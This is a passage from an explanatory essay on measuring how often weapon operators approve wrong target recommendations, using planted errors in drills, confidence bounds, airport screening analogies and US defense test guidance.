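The evaluator can instead plant wrong recommendations in a drill, ideally mistakes the software has made itself. To collect these, engineers can run the software on recordings of aircraft they know to be friendly and keep the tracks it labels hostile. If it mislabels one track in 10,000, they need three million recorded tracks to collect 300 errors, but a computer can process those without a crew.

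Changing the labels of randomly chosen friendly tracks would be easier, but it could make consent look far better than it is. In the earlier example of easy and hard aircraft, an operator misjudged 0.6 percent of all friendly aircraft but 42 percent of those that the software mislabeled. Random changes would put 99 percent of the planted errors on easy aircraft. The evaluator would then measure how much a wrong label persuades operators, but would mostly miss the effect of aircraft that both operators and the software find hard to judge.

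Peacetime recordings contain few decoys and little jamming, so the evaluator also has to construct some cases. These cases should differ in where the fault lies, because operators need different evidence to catch each kind of fault.

| Source of the fault | What the crew receives | What could reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Software | An accurate track of a friendly jet with the label "missile" | The speed, altitude and course on the display |
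| Sensor | A false track, or a real one with the wrong speed or direction | A second sensor, a flight list or a voice report |
| Outside information | Another unit's mistaken report that a jet is hostile, which the software also uses | The jet's own track, or a call to someone who knows the flight |

The crew must not be able to recognize a planted case by some accident of the test. A simulated track might move too smoothly, or the instructor might always plant an error just before lunch. The instructors in the room shouldn't know which cases are planted, since they could give them away. Afterward, the evaluator can ask crews to distinguish constructed errors from errors that the software made by itself. If they can, the constructed ones are not realistic enough. (Distinguishing a wrong recommendation from a right one is the skill under test, so success at that is no reason to discard the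 results.)

Besides false alarms, the drill needs real missile tracks with correct recommendations to fire, so that a crew can't get a perfect score by never firing.

### Comparing crews with and without the recommendation

To judge independence, the evaluator must compare the wrong-consent rate with *h*, the operators' error rate on friendly aircraft without a recommendation. Any gap may arise because the tracks that the machine gets wrong are also hard for operators, because the recommendation influences them, or both. To separate these effects, the evaluator shows each planted track with its wrong label to half the crews, chosen at random, and without a label to the other half. The second group's error rate is *q*₀.

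Suppose each measurement uses 300 independent trials, with these invented results:

| What operators judged | Errors in 300 trials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabeled aircraft, with the recommendation | 60 | *q* = 20% |
| The same aircraft, without it | 45 | *q*₀ = 15% |
| Ordinary friendly aircraft, without it | 6 | *h* = 2% |

The gap between *q* and *h* is 18 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 13 to 23, so consent is clearly not independent here. Shared difficulty accounts for 13 points of the gap, with an interval of 9 to 17. The recommendation's influence accounts for the other 5, but its interval runs from −1 to 11, so the evaluator can't be sure that the recommendation had any influence. The test would need about 900 trials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

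Showing that consent is independent is much harder than showing that it isn't. If both *q* and *h* are below 1 percent, a few hundred trials can't determine which is larger. An evaluator can usually establish only an upper limit on *q*.

### What a perfect score proves

If the true wrong-consent rate is *q* and the trials are independent, a crew will refuse all *n* wrong recommendations with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *q* that would make this result only 5 percent likely:

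(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

With no wrong consents, 300 trials support an upper bound of 1 percent on the rate of wrong consent, and 3,000 trials support 0.1 percent. A single wrong consent raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6 percent for 300 trials. A perfect score seems unlikely, because people in most published experiments on automation bias followed far more than 1 percent of wrong advice.

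These bounds assume that each trial provides new information, but 300 trials on a few crews provide much less. In the extreme case, each crew either refuses every wrong recommendation or approves every one. Testing ten crews 30 times each then provides no more information than testing each crew once, so the upper bound is 26 percent instead of 1 percent.

Real crews are less uniform. To adjust for repeated trials with the same crew, statisticians often divide the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials per crew and *r* is the correlation between results from the same crew. The table assumes a correlation of 0.1 and no wrong consents. The adjustment is only approximate when errors are this rare.

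| Crews | Trials per crew | Total trials | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound on *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 158 | 1.9% |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 77 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 28 | 11% |
| 30 | 100 | 3,000 | 275 | 1.1% |

If thirty crews complete 3,000 trials between them, their results support a bound of 1.1 percent rather than 0.1 percent. More trials with the same crews could not bring the bound below 1 percent, because their combined results are worth at most 30/0.1 = 300 independent trials. To lower the bound further, the evaluator needs more crews, and a small army may not have enough.

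Reusing tracks causes the same problem. If 300 crews all judge the same ten planted tracks, the evaluator learns a lot about how crews judge those tracks but very little about how they would judge others.

### Errors that come too often

If evaluators made every fifth recommendation wrong to save time, the crew would soon become suspicious. In a war, the first wrong recommendation might come after months of correct ones.

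People searching images can miss many more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when one picture in a hundred did. Rejecting a machine's recommendation is a different task, but a crew that rarely sees the machine make an error may well become careless in a similar way.

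The rarer the planted errors, the more drill time the test requires. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, 300 planted errors require 30,000 recommendations. At two minutes each, that is 1,000 hours of drills, or about 33 hours for each of 30 crews. This is feasible, but one error in 1,000 would take about 333 hours per crew.

An evaluator could instead give different crews different error rates. If crews approve 5 percent of wrong recommendations when one recommendation in ten is wrong, and 12 percent when one in fifty is, they probably approve an even larger share in a quiet deployment. Each crew's first planted error is especially informative because the crew has seen no earlier error to make it suspicious. But each crew has only one first error, so an army with 200 crews could not use first errors alone to support an upper bound below 1.5 percent on the approval rate, even if every crew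 refused.

Some wars also produce many false alarms, as in the earlier examples of heavy traffic. The evaluator should therefore test crews after a long run of correct recommendations and again after a long run of false ones, and count how many real missiles they refuse to fire at in each case.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airport security has used planted errors for decades. Threat image projection is software that inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides, the software shows a message that the reported threat was fictional or that the screener missed it. Supervisors can therefore measure performance during ordinary work, when screeners are as tired, bored or busy as usual.

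In *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (2005), Franziska Hofer and Adrian Schwaninger examined how well such data can measure individual screeners. They recommended combining results over long periods, because a screener sees too few fictional threats in a short time to give a reliable score. They also recommended using a large, representative library of threats and accounting for each image's difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded suitcase is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag. The same recommendations apply to planted tracks.

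Good results on inserted images don't guarantee good security. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Those tests also covered body scans and searches, so they don't measure how well X-ray screeners read images, but they exposed weaknesses that inserted images could not. Similarly, a drill at a Patriot console can't show whether a controller will answer the radio.

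Airport screeners also do a somewhat different job, because they look for a threat in a bag that is probably harmless, while an operator asked to consent has to spot a friendly aircraft that has been labeled hostile. Stopping a bag because of a fictional bomb delays the passenger by a few seconds, but a Patriot crew that approves a planted recommendation could launch a real missile. The evaluator must therefore disconnect the launchers with a device that does not depend on the crew's judgment, but if the crew knows that the launchers are disconnected, it also knows that this is a drill.

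Inserted threats may keep screeners more alert too. If so, the results are a fair guide to screeners' performance only while the insertions continue. An army could plant errors throughout peacetime training, but it would have to stop when the launchers went live, and the crews might then become less alert.

### What American testers must ask about operators

The most relevant current rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's behavior, including when it operates outside its expected limits. They must also evaluate whether users can recognize unexpected behavior and react in time to prevent unintended outcomes. Test strategies must include simulation for rare and dangerous conditions. The manual also provides for combining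 live equipment with simulated objects, which would let testers put a false track on a real console.

These rules allow a planted-error test but don't require one. The manual sets no maximum rate of wrong consent and doesn't require a comparison with operators who work without the recommendation. Looking for "unexpected behavior" may also miss errors, because a wrong label on a friendly jet can look normal.

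The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, comes closer to the question. It lists trust, automation bias and algorithm aversion among the things to measure in operators, though it says that measures of human-machine teamwork are still evolving. It warns that tests cover too few situations for outcomes alone to be sufficient, so testers must also find out whether people and machines made decisions for valid reasons. If a crew refuses a wrong recommendation because someone misread the track number, the refusal should not count as evidence of good judgment. The guidebook also recommends using representative troops, instead of engineers, contractors or "golden" crews, to judge the quality of training.

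One of the guidebook's main measures could still mislead an evaluator. It describes trust as properly calibrated when an operator's reliance on the system matches the system's performance. Suppose 95 of 100 recommendations are right, and an operator approves 95 of the 100 at random. Reliance matches performance, yet *q* is 0.95. Checking calibration separately in different conditions, as the guidebook advises, would help, but an evaluator can measure *q* itself only by counting how many wrong recommendations the operator approves.

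Both documents also have gaps. The guidebook is not aimed at systems whose only AI is a set of human-written rules, which it treats as ordinary software. Patriot's 2003 classifier, as the British board described it, is probably one of these. The manual excludes generative AI, including language models, until suitable test procedures mature.

Yet the Pentagon is adopting language models fastest. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release. A new board can waive testing requirements not set by statute, presumably including parts of the manual. They add that the president's June memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out and directed no money to it. They worry that operators will defer too much to articulate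 recommendations with precise coordinates, but also that operators will learn to distrust and bypass models whose failures nobody has documented.

The offices that would oversee such tests also have limited capacity. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February the Pentagon's independent testing office had only 15 of roughly 110 programs in one fast-track category on its oversight list. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit agency, counts 378 military uses of AI and finds that the office overseeing their responsible use faces workforce problems. The uses it examined included automatic target recognition.

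### Who has to prove what

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that governments should not rely on human oversight until they have evidence that it works. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies, mostly for civilian decisions, and concluded that people are largely unable to perform the oversight expected of them and that the policies make flawed algorithms look more acceptable than they are. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review that case before the agency went ahead.

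Applied to consent, Green's rule would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to count the operator as a check. A developer with no evidence would have to set *q* to 1, much as fuze analysts assume that software will fail. The developer could still keep the operator, since consent has other purposes and an untested operator may catch many errors, but couldn't subtract those errors from the predicted number of wrong attacks.

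Military officers could object that even a realistic test cannot reproduce combat. Crews in a drill know that nobody will die. They have slept, their radios usually work, and no enemy has studied their software to learn what makes it fail. A demand for proof under realistic conditions could therefore be impossible to meet, and commanders would have to treat experienced crews as worthless.

The objection is right about the limits of testing, but it doesn't justify assuming a low *q*. The higher stakes of combat could make crews more or less careful than in a drill, so a developer has no grounds for claiming that crews will do better in war. The same objection applies to radars and missiles, and armies still test those before relying on them.

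Drills can also be more realistic than they usually are. The Defense Science Board, as Hawley quotes it, wanted Patriot training to include confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises." Evaluators can keep crews awake, cut off a radio and have a separate team design decoys. If crews approve 40 percent of wrong recommendations even in a calm drill, that is a good reason to redesign the display or the procedure without waiting for a perfect test.

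### Giving credit for a poor bound

A developer often has only a small test. If 20 independent crews each refuse one wrong recommendation, the upper bound on *q* is about 14 percent. That is a poor bound by the standards of weapon safety, but the developer can still reasonably claim that consent prevents at least 86 percent of wrong attacks of the kind tested. The safety case should use the 14 percent bound rather than the observed rate of zero.

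The credit should also depend on the source of the fault. Suppose the software wrongly recommends attacking one friendly aircraft in 1,000, with 70 percent of those errors due to the software and 30 percent to the sensor. A test supports a bound of 2 percent for software errors, but nobody has tested sensor errors. A developer who applied the 2 percent to everything would predict one wrong attack per 50,000 friendly aircraft. With *q* set to 1 for sensor errors, the rate is

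0.0007 × 0.02 + 0.0003 × 1 ≈ 0.00031,

or about one in 3,200. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the sensor, so a flight list or a second radar, together with a test of whether crews use it, would improve the safety case more than another thousand trials with software errors.

If the rate of wrong recommendations is also known only as an upper bound, the final figure depends on both bounds being correct. If each bound has 95 percent confidence, the guaranteed confidence that both hold is only 90 percent. A developer who wants 95 percent confidence in the final figure therefore needs a higher confidence level for each bound.

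Any bound applies only to the conditions of the test. If crews had 40 seconds in the drill but will have 10 in service, the developer needs a new test. A software update also requires a new test, even if it reduces errors. If the update mostly removes errors that operators would have caught, *q* can rise, as in the earlier example of a retrained classifier. The evaluator must collect the new software's mistakes and show them to the crews. Until that test is done, the developer should set *q* back to 1.
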